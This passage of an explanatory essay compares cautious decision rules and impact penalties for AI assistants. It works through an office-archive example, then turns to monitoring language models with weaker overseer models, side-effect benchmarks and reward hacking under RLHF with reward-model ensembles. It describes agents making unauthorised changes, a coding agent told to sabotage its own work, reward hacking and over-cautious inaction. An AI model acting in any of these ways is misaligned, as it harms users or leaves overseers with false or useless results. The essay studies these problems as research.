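The paper also defines a worst-case version of the reward, which replaces the sum with the lowest V(s′) and has no baseline. In an example comparing it with the losses-only reward, several agents take turns playing with a doll, and the first must decide where to leave it. With the worst-case reward, it moves the doll to shorten the longest walk anyone will have. With the losses-only reward, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make things worse for agent 6. In this case, a worst-case reward without a status quo baseline makes the agent intervene.

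Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues worked out the doll example as an illustration and didn't measure how often the losses-only reward prevents harm. Their figures for two agents working at once come from a different reward, which gives the first agent a share of the second's reward. With a small weight on the second agent's reward, the first agent returned a shared key, which lowered its own total by 1 and raised the second's from −123 to −33. The researchers acknowledge that rewards for different agents may be on very different scales, which is the problem of units again.

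We can compare the ways of adding up impact by applying them to the office table, with order (v1) as the assistant's goal and doing nothing as the baseline. The score is the goal value minus a weight times the measured impact, with no further scaling.

| Measure of impact | Tidying | Reorganising | Weights at which the assistant tidies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change, up or down | 4 | 10 | None |
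| Sum of changes, up or down | 8 | 24 | 0.38 to 0.5 |
| Average loss | 0.33 | 2.67 | 2.6 to 12 |
| Largest loss | 1 | 8 | 0.86 to 4 |

The last row is Taylor's rule with a goal, where the weight is 1/ε. In this table, the two measures that ignore gains leave a designer far more room for error, since their highest suitable weight is more than four times their lowest. The average loss and the largest loss leave the same room here only because v3 is the one hypothesis under which any action causes a loss. If there were a hundred equally likely hypotheses and an action lost 100 under one of them, the average loss would be 1 and the largest loss would be 100.

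### From gridworlds to language models

The gridworld experiments are now mainly of historical interest. They showed which baselines create bad incentives, but only on maps small enough for the agent to learn every consequence. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) reports that attainable utility preservation also worked in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose patterns change by themselves. The thesis also describes side effects as a game in which the AI learns its real objective only later. The best strategy in this game is to maximise expected performance over the plausible objectives, so this justification for limiting impact relies on averages rather than worst cases.

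Newer agents also involve a choice of baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses stepwise inaction, because comparing with the starting state might penalise changes the agent didn't cause. Its penalty covers only negative effects, so the earlier off-switch results are a reason to test separately how such an agent responds to shutdown.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted attainable utility preservation to language models. A main model scores the possible actions, and several weaker models, the overseers, score them too. If qᵢ is the score from overseer i and a₀ is a cautious baseline action, the system picks the action with the highest value of

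U(a) − λ × sum over i of |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|.

The designers set a target for how often violations may happen. The system raises λ after a violation and lowers it after a safe action, so the designers don't have to guess its value.

One test used *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a text adventure from a collection called MACHIAVELLI, in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers, each concerned with a different ethical question. The results are averages over ten runs of 100 steps.

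| Setting | Avoidable violations | Reward in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

With a 15% target, the system had far fewer violations than with no penalty and lost no measurable reward, since the difference of 1.5 is well within the variation between runs. The 5% target reduced the reward considerably. In a second experiment, a coding agent sometimes had instructions to sabotage its own work. The share of all tasks on which the system accepted sabotaged code also stayed close to the targets.

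Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss approaches the target or falls below it, even if the situations are adversarial. The guarantee is weak at first. If a λ of 1 were enough to make the system always choose the baseline action, the proven limit after 100 steps with the game's settings would still be 11 percentage points above the target. The proof also assumes that the baseline action never causes a loss and that somebody observes each loss afterwards. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that a long-run average gives little protection against a very rare catastrophe. The system also learns from violations, so it has to commit some first.

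Other recent tests measured how often ordinary agents cause side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 language models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, much like the work of the office assistant. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorised and counted any other change as collateral damage. They found collateral damage in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal, which an ordinary test would count as successes.

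The models did worst on ambiguous requests, such as a request to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when there are two such emails. The models had instructions to ask which one the user meant in such cases, but they made a change without asking in 38.8% of runs. On the other tasks, the rate of collateral damage was 8.4%. The rates for individual models ranged from 5.5% to 25.9%, although every model achieved 85% to 96% of the goals. The benchmark does not weight unauthorised changes by severity, so a needless comment on a ticket counts as much as a cancelled series of meetings.

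*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) reports that coding agents had an average task accuracy of over 95.1% but completed the task without causing harm only 37.0% of the time. The researchers built the benchmark to bring out this kind of failure, so the figure doesn't measure how often it happens in everyday use.

### A direct comparison

None of these tests on language models includes an agent that follows maximin, so they can't show whether maximin would limit impact better than a penalty. A small change to the system that Overman and Bayati built could allow a direct comparison. The same overseers would score the same actions against the same baseline, but one version would add up all the changes in their scores, as the system does now, and the other would use only the largest drop.

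The two versions can favour different actions. Suppose all five overseers give the baseline action 8 out of 10. Action A gets 2 from one overseer and 8 from the others, while action B gets 6.5 from all five. The changes add up to 6 for A and 7.5 for B, so the penalty favours A. The largest drop is 6 for A and 1.5 for B, so the worst-case version favours B. If serious harms are often visible to only one overseer, the worst-case version should prevent more of them, but it will block useful actions for no benefit if single overseers often raise false alarms.

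A fair test would compare the versions at the same rate of task completion, since an agent can avoid every side effect by doing nothing. Researchers would need to choose the weights on one set of tasks and measure harm on another, using checks hidden from both the agent and the overseers. They would also need to record how serious each harm was and run enough trials to catch rare harms. A test of 100 runs has about a 90% chance of missing a harm that occurs, on average, once in 1,000 runs. Repeating the test with a different baseline would show whether any advantage came from the worst-case rule or from the choice of baseline.

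## When caution becomes inaction

Maximin leads the office assistant to do nothing because the designers gave doing nothing a value of 0 under every hypothesis, as though its result were certain, and both other actions have negative values under v3. Under these conditions, the size of the possible gains makes no difference. If tidying were worth 1,000 under v1 and v2 and −0.01 under v3, the assistant would still leave the archive alone.

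An assistant using maximin can sometimes avoid inaction by choosing at random, if different actions lose under different hypotheses. Suppose it has time for only one of the two jobs described earlier. One is worth 4 under v1 and −1 under v3, and the other is worth −1 under v1 and 4 under v3. Choosing between them with a fair coin is worth 1.5 on average under either hypothesis, so the assistant would toss the coin rather than do nothing.

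Longer lists of hypotheses make inaction more likely. A new hypothesis can lower an action's worst case but never raise it, while the value of doing nothing stays at 0. If each hypothesis independently had a 5% chance of counting a useful action as a loss, the action would have a 36% chance of passing 20 hypotheses and only a 0.6% chance of passing 100. Including both a hypothesis and its exact opposite can stop the AI at once, as in Taylor's design.

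Under the other rules, a single possible loss is not enough to make the assistant do nothing. Under the Hurwicz criterion, it does nothing only if η exceeds gain / (gain + loss) for every action, where the gain is the action's best case and the loss is the size of its worst. That ratio is 0.8 for tidying and about 0.56 for reorganising. Under minimax regret, the assistant does nothing only if every other action has a maximum regret above 10, which is the maximum regret of doing nothing.

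### Paying for an answer

The assistant could ask the employer what she wants. Suppose interrupting her reduces value by 0.5 under every hypothesis, and she then says truthfully which hypothesis is correct. The assistant reorganises the archive if she names v1 or v2, and leaves it alone if she names v3.

| Action | v1 | v2 | v3 | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
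| Tidy a little | 4 | 3 | −1 | −1 | 6 |
| Reorganise the archive | 10 | 6 | −8 | −8 | 8 |
| Ask, then act on the answer | 9.5 | 5.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Maximin still picks doing nothing. If v3 is true, the assistant interrupts the employer about an archive it should leave alone, and under maximin this loss of 0.5 outweighs a possible gain of 9.5. Minimax regret picks asking, and so does the Hurwicz criterion for any η between about 0.06 and 0.95, because asking scores 9.5 − 10η. Asking is also better than tidying under all three hypotheses, so maximality rejects tidying once asking is an option, but it still permits the other three options.

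The highest price that the assistant would pay for the answer shows how much each rule values information:

| Rule | Choice without the question | Highest price for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Do nothing | 0 |
| Hurwicz criterion, η = 0.9 | Do nothing | 1 |
| Hurwicz criterion, η = 0.6 | Tidy a little | 3 |
| Minimax regret | Tidy a little | 6 |
| Expected value, equal probabilities | Reorganise the archive | 2.67 |
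| Maximality | All three permitted | Permits any price up to 6, requires none |

Minimax regret can make the assistant give up too much value to ask a question. If asking reduces the value of the outcome by 5, it is worth 5, 1 and −5 under the three hypotheses. The assistant still asks, because the largest regret from asking is 5 instead of 6. With equal probabilities, asking would be worth only 0.33 on average, compared with 2 for tidying.

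Maximin's price is 0 because information can't raise the worth of an outcome above that of the best available action. Whatever the assistant learns, its guarantee can't exceed

min over v of (max over a of v(a)).

Under v3 the best action is to do nothing, so this limit is 0, which the assistant can already guarantee without asking. With the status quo baseline, a single hypothesis under which doing nothing is best therefore makes every question worthless under maximin.

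### How maximin can learn

If every hypothesis leaves something to gain, maximin can make use of evidence. Taylor gives an example in *minimax as an approach to reduced impact ai* with two hypotheses and three outcomes:

| Outcome | v1 | v2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 5 | 0 |
| x2 | 0 | 5 |
| x3 | 3 | 3 |

Without further information, maximin picks the compromise, x3. Suppose the AI will first receive a free observation, either o1 or o2. If v1 is correct, it sees o1 with probability 75%, and if v2 is correct, it sees o2 with the same probability. Choosing x1 after o1 and x2 after o2 has an expected value of 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 under either hypothesis, so maximin prefers this policy to the compromise.

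The AI needs only the probability of each observation under each hypothesis, not a prior over the two hypotheses. The policy would beat the compromise at any reliability above 60%, and at 75% the AI would accept a loss of up to 0.75 to get the observation. If it knew only that the reliability was between 55% and 90%, the policy's worst case would be 2.75, and the AI would choose the compromise.

Taylor noticed that this way of learning conflicts with her safety guarantee, which depends on the AI having all its designers' information. If that information already covers whatever a later observation could reveal about the right hypothesis, the AI can't learn anything more from the observation. She saw no clear way to fix this without weakening the guarantee.

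### When a plan and a later choice differ

The AI must also choose its policy before it sees the observation. If it waits until it has seen o1 and only then applies maximin, both hypotheses remain possible, because it would also see o1 a quarter of the time if v2 were true. The worst case is now 0 for x1 and 3 for the compromise, so the AI takes the compromise and the observation has been useless. An agent that began with equal probabilities would still choose x1 as planned, because after o1 it would give v1 a probability of 0.75 and x1 would average 3.75.

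Choosing step by step can even make information harmful. In 1967 I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of someone who maximises it. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) explains how this fails for a person who has a range of probabilities and judges each option by its lowest expected utility across that range, as Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed.

In their example, two urns hold 10 marbles each. Half of the 20 marbles are black and half are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin selects an urn, and a marble is drawn from it. A person may take a bet that wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Before she knows which urn was selected, the chance of black is one half however the marbles are divided, so the bet is worth 1 on average and she takes it. Once she knows the urn, the chance of black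 may be anything from 0 to 1. The bet is then worth between −1 and 3 on average, and she refuses it. She can foresee this, so she would pay any price below 1 to avoid finding out which urn it is.

Bradley and Steele compare her to a committee of two. Mrs Black is sure that all the black marbles are in one urn, and Mr White is sure that they are in the other. Each would welcome the information if they alone then decided whether to bet. But a committee that refuses any bet either member considers bad will refuse this one whichever urn they hear about, so both members would rather pay to remain ignorant.

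The person would have no reason to pay if she could commit herself to taking the bet whatever she learned. The usual approach, which Bradley and Steele follow, doesn't allow this. Under this approach, she should predict her later choices and plan around them. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld, who also favours it, objects that rules like hers lead to incoherent sequences of choices because they violate the independence axiom. His argument treats theories differently if they leave options unranked. Bradley and Steele prove that maximality never requires anyone to pay to avoid free evidence, although it may permit it.

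Some economists think this conflict is less damaging than it looks. Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, argues that we should compare plans with later choices using the contingencies the decision maker actually envisages. On his analysis, people turn down information only if it would compromise other information they expected to receive. Galanis (2021) finds that, for a single decision maker, information always has a positive value exactly when one half of the consistency condition holds.

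An AI that calculates a policy once and follows it may therefore act differently from one that recalculates at every step, even if both use maximin with the same hypotheses. In Taylor's example, only the AI that keeps to its original policy can learn. But its designers have to accept that after o1 it will take x1, which has a worst case of 0, even though a guaranteed 3 is available. A supervisor who inspected the AI then might conclude that it had stopped being cautious.

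### The harm of doing nothing

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers whether regulators should follow maximin under Knightian uncertainty, where they can identify the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. He starts from conditions under which Rawls thought the rule made sense: the person choosing has no reliable probabilities and cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and the other options have outcomes that person could hardly accept.

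Sunstein objects that a precaution with almost no downside needs no special rule to justify it, and that real precautions usually have large downsides. Eliminating the worst cases from artificial intelligence would also eliminate great benefits to health, safety and income. A society that spent heavily on even one possible catastrophe of unknown probability might have nothing left to deal with extremely bad hazards that have a 90% chance.

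He recommends asking how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and how much people give up by avoiding it. Suppose one option is worth between −5 and 10, and another between −6 and 15. Maximin picks the first, which is sensible only if the difference between −5 and −6 matters a great deal. In the office, doing nothing instead of tidying avoids a possible loss of 1 and gives up a possible gain of 4. Doing nothing instead of reorganising avoids a possible loss of 8 and gives up a possible gain of 10, so caution is easier to defend there.

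Sunstein does not reject maximin altogether. Economists often object that it assumes infinite risk aversion, but he replies that this objection depends on probabilities, which nobody has under Knightian uncertainty. He also considers strong protective measures reasonable when a catastrophe of unknown probability is possible and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, even if some measures prove excessive.

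The status quo baseline can hide the harm of inaction. Suppose that under v1 the archive contains an unpaid bill, and the employer will lose 3 unless somebody finds it. If doing nothing is worth −3 under v1 and the other values in the table stay the same, maximin picks tidying because it has the best worst case, at −1. But the baseline requires doing nothing to be worth 0 under every hypothesis, so the designers add 3 to every value under v1, and maximin picks doing nothing again. The employer still loses 3, but that loss now appears in the calculation as a gain the assistant could have provided.

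Stuart Armstrong gives an example in which an AI unexpectedly finds a red button connected to nuclear weapons. Pressing it may start a launch or cancel one. Suppose a launch is worth −100 and no launch is worth 0. Pressing and not pressing have the same worst case and the same best case, so maximin and the Hurwicz criterion rank them equally. Minimax regret does too, since each has a largest regret of 100. If the designers instead set inaction to 0 in both cases, pressing is worth either −100 or 100. The AI then leaves the button alone under maximin, and also under the Hurwicz criterion if η is above 0.5, but only because the designers chose inaction as the zero point.

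Armstrong used the button to show that nobody has a principled way to set an AI's degree of caution. A setting that works well in one possible world may be disastrous in another.

An overly cautious AI also loses money for whoever deploys it. Alex Turner, who worked on attainable utility preservation, told AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, that even if researchers found a good measure of impact, he expected competition to push firms to allow their systems a little more impact each time. He thought that with many firms deciding independently, some would go too far. A setting that makes an AI nearly useless may therefore give little protection, because firms will change it.

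### Measured costs of pessimism

Most measurements of how much pessimism reduces performance come from agents that are uncertain about their surroundings rather than about human values. Many of these agents use Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run reward of each action by trial and error. A 1994 version maximises the worst-case return. Cohen and Hutter, citing a survey by García and Fernández (2015), report that Chris Gaskett found in 2003 that such extreme pessimism was "more harmful than helpful" in experiments.

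Gaskett tested a milder version, in which the agent assumes that at each later step it will take the worst action with a fixed probability and the best action otherwise. This resembles the Hurwicz criterion with a low η, but the pessimism builds up over a long task. If the probability is 10% per step, the assumed chance of at least one worst action is 65% over ten steps and 88% over twenty.

Pessimism can also prevent learning when there is no danger. *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (2020) analyses an agent with two actions, which give rewards of 0.1 and 1. The agent starts by estimating both at 0 and always takes the action with the higher estimate, breaking ties at random. Half the time it tries the worse action first. Its estimate for that action then rises above 0, so it never tries the better one. Averaged over both cases, it earns 0.55 per attempt in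 the long run, when it could have earned 1.

An agent that can't experiment has a better reason to be pessimistic. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) studies agents that learn only from existing records. Such an agent may choose an action because the records happen to make it look better than it is. Pessimism reduces these overestimates but adds underestimates, and the paper includes a parameter that sets the degree of pessimism, from none to full. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) considers an agent whose observations an attacker can falsify. The paper proves a limit on how far a pessimistic policy can fall below the best result possible without attacks.

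The right amount of pessimism may also change during training. *Balanced Q-learning* (2021) replaces the usual estimate of future reward with a weighted average of an optimistic and a pessimistic term, and adjusts the weight as the agent learns. The paper concludes that overestimating can be better for some tasks and underestimating for others. This supports an adjustable η over a fixed one, though the paper uses its weight to speed up learning, not to express how much anyone minds a loss.

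In Overman and Bayati's more recent test of language models on a text adventure, the strictest target made the system lose about three quarters of the reward it could have gained by departing from its cautious baseline action. Always taking the baseline action still earned a good reward, whereas the office assistant achieves nothing if it always takes the cautious action.

### What each remedy gives up

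Designers can make a cautious assistant more useful in several ways. The table applies them to the office example, where the assistant can ask the question, but doing so subtracts 0.5 from the outcome's value. Remedies that need probabilities use 0.6 for v1, 0.37 for v2 and 0.03 for v3, except the soft minimum, which weights all three equally.

| Remedy | What the assistant does | What the designers give up |
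|---|---|---|
| Smaller set, with a threshold of 95% | Reorganises without asking | Any protection if v3 is true |
| Lower η, such as 0.9 | Asks | The guarantee against any loss |
| Soft minimum, with k = 1 | Asks | Up to 1.1 of the worst-case value |
| Percentile rule, using the 5th percentile | Reorganises without asking | Any concern for the size of rarer losses |
| Mentor | Lets the mentor decide when deferring looks better | The mentor's time |
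| Asking as the baseline | Asks | 0.5 if v3 is true |

A smaller set can take the assistant straight from doing nothing to reorganising, without asking the question first, because the downside of asking is too large when v3 is in the set and the assistant sees no need to ask once v3 is removed. The designers should therefore choose carefully what to leave out. *Q-Learning under Finite Model Uncertainty* (2024) criticises the common practice of including every model within a certain distance of a reference model, because it doesn't let the decision maker control precisely which alternatives count as plausible. The paper uses a finite set of models instead.

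A threshold does let an agent that decides step by step learn from evidence. Suppose the AI in Taylor's example starts with equal probabilities and keeps receiving independent observations. After three in a row that favour v1, the probability of v1 is 27/28, or about 96%. That is enough for the AI to drop v2 and take x1 if the threshold is 95%, but with a threshold of 99% it needs five such observations in a row.

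A percentile rule also ignores unlikely results, but separately for each action. The 5th percentile for reorganising is 6, because the loss under v3 has a probability of only 3%. It would still be 6 if that loss were 8 million instead of 8. If the probability of v3 rose to 6%, the 5th percentile would fall to −8 and the assistant would do nothing.

Lowering η keeps every hypothesis in the set, and in this example even a small reduction from 1 makes the assistant ask. If it could not ask, the assistant would act only if η were below 0.8.

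A soft minimum gives low values extra weight without ignoring the others. Commenters on *minimax as an approach to reduced impact ai* suggested trying one, or using a rule that starts out close to an average and approaches maximin as the AI's resources grow. One common form is

S(a) = −(1/k) × ln(average over v of exp(−k × v(a))).

When k is close to 0, S(a) is close to the average value, and as k grows it approaches the worst case. With n equally weighted hypotheses, the chosen action's worst case is at most ln(n)/k below the best worst case of any available action. In the office example, the assistant asks when k is below about 2.2 and otherwise does nothing. Splitting v3 into several versions changes the result because the formula uses an average. Changing the unit of value also changes the result.

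A mentor can show the agent what is safe, as in Cohen and Hutter's design, but the designers must decide whether the mentor acts or only supervises. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor who only watches may fail to recognise that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never have carried it out. Shah, commenting on their work, questioned whether any method that ignores what people value can be safe enough to rule out every catastrophe and still useful enough to replace other kinds of AI.

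The least drastic remedy is to let the AI ask questions at a small penalty, and Regan and Boutilier's experiments suggest that well-chosen questions can settle a decision without settling every value. But reducing the penalty isn't enough for maximin unless it falls to zero. The designers can solve this by assigning the value 0 under every hypothesis to asking instead of to doing nothing. Doing nothing then has a worst case of −9.5, tidying −5.5 and reorganising −7.5, so maximin picks asking.

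The assistant would then ask even when the employer is almost certain to say no. Forty separate questions would leave her worse off by 20, which is more than a successful reorganisation is worth. If one answer shows which hypothesis is true for many tasks, the assistant should ask once and remember the answer. The designers also need a default in case she doesn't reply, so they still have to choose between acting and doing nothing.

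### How much caution is too much

For everyday tasks, records of outcomes could settle much of the dispute. Suppose many employers use the same assistant, and the developers find out how often v3 is correct. Asking lowers the worth of the result by 0.5. If v1 and v2 are equally common among the remaining employers, asking still has the highest average worth when v3 is correct for about 6% to 94% of all employers. An assistant that does nothing in that range is too cautious by the standard of average results.

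To collect such records, researchers would have to count missed benefits as well as harm. A useful test would include tasks where doing nothing is the worst choice, such as finding the unpaid bill before it is due. Researchers would run the same system at several levels of caution and report completed work, damage, missed deadlines and interruptions separately. They would then repeat the comparison in different settings, because Armstrong objects that a level of caution that works in one setting may fail in another.

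People would still have to decide how many missed benefits are worth accepting to prevent one loss. The employer can decide this for her own archive. The red button case has no records of earlier cases to draw on, and many of the people who would suffer from a wrong decision never agreed to let the AI make it.

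## What happens when the range is wrong

The rules compared so far assume that the value interval is correct. If the true value lies outside it, a cautious rule plans for the wrong worst case. The interval may be wrong because the designers left out the correct hypothesis, included one that nobody should take seriously, or listed the right hypotheses but misjudged what an action is worth under them.

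### Missing and spurious hypotheses

Suppose the designers of the office assistant never think of v3. Maximin then picks reorganising the archive, which appears to guarantee at least 6. But if v3 is true, the employer loses 8.

Now suppose they keep v3 and add −v1, the reverse of v1, which describes an employer who wants as much disorder as possible. Under −v1, tidying is worth −4 and reorganising −10. As in Taylor's design, a hypothesis and its opposite together stop the assistant. It would still do nothing if the employer told it that v3 is false, because only evidence against −v1 can get it to act.

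The table shows how both errors affect the five positions, with η = 0.6 for the Hurwicz criterion and equal probabilities for expected value.

| Rule | Original three hypotheses | v3 left out | −v1 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Do nothing | Reorganise | Do nothing |
| Hurwicz criterion | Tidy | Reorganise | Do nothing |
| Minimax regret | Tidy | Reorganise | Tidy |
| Expected value | Reorganise | Reorganise | Tidy |
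| Maximality | All three permitted | Only reorganising permitted | All three permitted |

When v3 is missing, every rule leads to the reorganisation, so choosing a different rule doesn't protect against leaving out a hypothesis. Cohen and Hutter's guarantee likewise assumes that the agent's set includes the true world-model.

The choice of rule matters much more when the list is too long. Minimax regret still picks tidying, because tidying's regret under −v1 is 4, less than the 6 it already had under v1. Expected value switches from reorganising to tidying only because equal probabilities give −v1 a quarter of the total. If −v1 had a probability of 1% and the others shared the rest equally, the assistant would still reorganise. Under expected value, designers can therefore include a doubtful hypothesis if they can give it a small probability, whereas under maximin they have to decide whether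 it belongs on the list at all.

### Misplaced ends

An action's Hurwicz score is ηL + (1 − η)U, where L and U are the lower and upper ends of its interval. If the designers overestimate L by e, the score is too high by ηe, and if they overestimate U by e, it is too high by (1 − η)e.

At η = 0.5, tidying scores 1.5 and reorganising scores 1, so the assistant tidies. If the designers overrate the best case of reorganising by more than 1, the assistant reorganises instead. For example, if they put the best case at 11.5 instead of 10, reorganising scores 1.75, and the assistant destroys a filing system it would otherwise have left mostly intact.

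The next table shows how large an error must be to change the choice at other values of η. The rival is the closest alternative whose value is uncertain.

| η | Choice | Rival | Gap in score | Overrating the rival's best case changes the choice above | Overrating its worst case changes the choice above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Tidy | Reorganise | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | Tidy | Reorganise | 1.8 | 4.5 | 3 |
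| 0.9 | Do nothing | Tidy | 0.5 | 5 | 0.56 |
| 1 (maximin) | Do nothing | Tidy | 1 | No error is large enough | 1 |

A higher η reduces the harm from overly optimistic estimates of the best case, but it makes the choice depend more on the estimate of the worst case. The worst case is often harder to estimate because the worst outcomes are rare and may never have happened. If either end of each range may be off by up to e, the gap between two uncertain actions may be off by up to 2e. At η = 0.5, the assistant can be sure of preferring tidying to reorganising only if no end is off by more than 0.25.

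The other rules also make the same choice if the error is small enough. If the AI overrates reorganising under v1 by e, the largest regret of tidying rises from 6 to 6 + e. The largest regret of reorganising is 8, so minimax regret switches to reorganising when e exceeds 2. Expected value weights an error in one entry by the probability of that hypothesis, so with three equally likely hypotheses the average changes by only a third of the error.

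### The optimiser's curse

An assistant that compares many plans and picks the one with the highest estimate is more likely to pick one it has overestimated. Statisticians call this the optimiser's curse. The calculations above don't account for it, because they assume that errors are equally likely for every action.

Suppose the assistant considers several plans, each with a true worst case of −1. The errors in its estimates of these worst cases follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. No single estimate is biased, but the highest one exceeds the truth by about 1.5 on average if there are 10 plans, 2.5 if there are 100 and 3.2 if there are 1,000. Even with 10 plans, the plan with the highest estimate appears to have a worst case of about 0.5, so maximin prefers it to doing nothing.

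Even when most lower bounds are correct, a search for the highest one can consistently pick a plan whose bound is wrong. Suppose there are 1,000 plans, all worth 0. The assistant gives 950 of them a lower bound of −1, which is correct, and the other 50 a lower bound of 3, which is too high. Although 95% of the bounds are correct, the search picks one of those 50 plans every time.

Stricter bounds help if the number of plans is known. Limiting each bound's probability of failure to 0.005% is enough to keep the chance of any failure among 1,000 bounds below 5%. If the errors follow a bell curve, this requires a margin of 3.9 standard deviations below the estimate instead of 1.6. But a program that can write any text chooses among far more than 1,000 options, and nobody has enough data to know the shape of the curve that far into its tail. Choosing by expected value has the same weakness unless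 the prior is right, in which case applying Bayes's theorem has already lowered the estimates that look too good.

### Training a language model on preferences

Language models provide most of the evidence about how estimated ranges hold up under a search. Developers commonly train these models to score well on a reward model, as described earlier. They call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. If r is the reward model's score, the standard version assumes that a person prefers answer y to answer y′ with probability

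σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

A lead of 1 point means that about 73% of people would prefer y, and a lead of 3 points means about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The developers then train the language model to maximise

average r(y) − λ × KL,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave before this training. The penalty weight λ limits that movement. In the ideal solution, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(r(y)/λ). With λ = 0.1, overrating an answer by 1 point makes it about 22,000 times as likely, relative to the others, as it should be.

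This is how the optimiser's curse leads to reward hacking, in which a language model earns high scores for answers that people wouldn't want. A simpler method, best-of-n sampling, has the same weakness. Developers leave the language model unchanged, have it write n answers, and use the one that scores highest.

Pessimism is meant to keep an AI from choosing answers whose value is uncertain. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) describes a choice between two actions, one with a slightly higher estimated reward but much more uncertainty. Ordinary training favours the more uncertain action, and so does direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. A rule that uses a lower bound on the reward would favour the other action.

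### The first tests of ensembles

In 2023, Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine the scores of five reward models: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. To know the true value of every answer, they used a larger reward model, with 7 billion parameters, in place of human judgement. This model labelled the training data for the smaller ones, and in some runs the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

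With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles improved the final result by about 30% over single reward models when the labels were clean, and by about 75% when they were noisy. The true score did not fall under either pessimistic rule as the search grew, but it did fall under the mean when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, pessimism alone only reduced the problem, but adding a small penalty (λ = 0.01) removed it. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably lowered performance.

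Later that year, Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion with preferences from real people. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models by starting from five separately pretrained language models and training each with five random seeds. Reward models of the same size were about equally accurate on familiar data, but two from different pretrained models disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

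This variety helped. In one comparison on summaries, answers produced using a single reward model beat the original model's 85.3% of the time on average. Averaging the scores of an ensemble raised this to 87.3% when its members shared their pretraining and 90% when their pretraining differed. Taking the minimum score, the rule closest to maximin, did worse overall than the alternatives.

Some errors remained in every ensemble. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a model to be helpful, the share of its answers that contained lists rose to about 50%. In the preference data, only about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists. Summaries became twice as long in one task, while in another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. In each case, the reward models all gave the changed outputs higher scores. In the office example, this is like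 asking five advisers when none of them has thought of v3.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well for borderline cases that resemble the training data, but underestimate it for cases far from that data. Training moves a language model towards answers far from the data, where all the reward models may extend the same mistaken pattern.

### One formula for several kinds of pessimism

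In June 2026, Hahami and colleagues showed that the three ways of combining scores are versions of a single formula. They treat an answer's reward as a probability distribution and imagine an adversary who may replace it with a less favourable one. The adversary pays a price of λ times the KL divergence between the two distributions. The lowest value the adversary can reach is

−λ × ln(average of exp(−r/λ)).

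This is the soft minimum described earlier, with k = 1/λ, so a very large λ gives the mean and a λ close to 0 gives the minimum. If the rewards follow a bell curve, the formula gives exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2λ, so developers needn't tune the deduction separately. Hahami and colleagues use the same λ for the adversary and the training penalty, although they note that the two could differ.

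The choice between the rules is then a choice about the shape of the uncertainty. One of their illustrations has ten reward models, of which eight approve of a suspect answer and two object. Suppose the eight give it a score of 2 and the two give it −2:

| λ | Exact formula | Mean minus variance/(2λ) |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −3.92 |
| Close to 0 | −2 | Falls without limit |

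At λ = 1 the simpler rule isn't cautious enough, and at λ = 0.25 it scores the answer lower than any of the ten did. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the simpler rule as a default, because small ensembles give too little information about the shape of the distribution to support a more elaborate one. Even the variance is hard to estimate. With five members, the estimate is typically off by about 71% of the true variance, and by the same formula, reducing that to 10% would take about 200 members.

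The mathematics doesn't establish that uncertainty should lower a score. When Hahami and colleagues treat a high reward as evidence that an answer is the best one and average over the uncertainty, they get the same formula with the signs reversed, so uncertainty raises the score. They choose the pessimistic version to prevent reward hacking.

The paper contains no experiments, but its formulas show the limits of pessimism. If all five reward models wrongly give an answer 3 points, the mean, the minimum and the soft minimum are all 3 and the variance is 0, so no setting of λ changes the answer's score.

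Measuring how often pairs of reward models make the same mistake isn't enough to rule this out. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites a 2026 result that correlations between pairs can't show how often all the models in an ensemble fail together. Suppose three judges are each wrong on half of a set of difficult answers, and any two are both wrong on a quarter. All three could be wrong together on a quarter of the answers, or on none.

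### Testing the bounds on existing data

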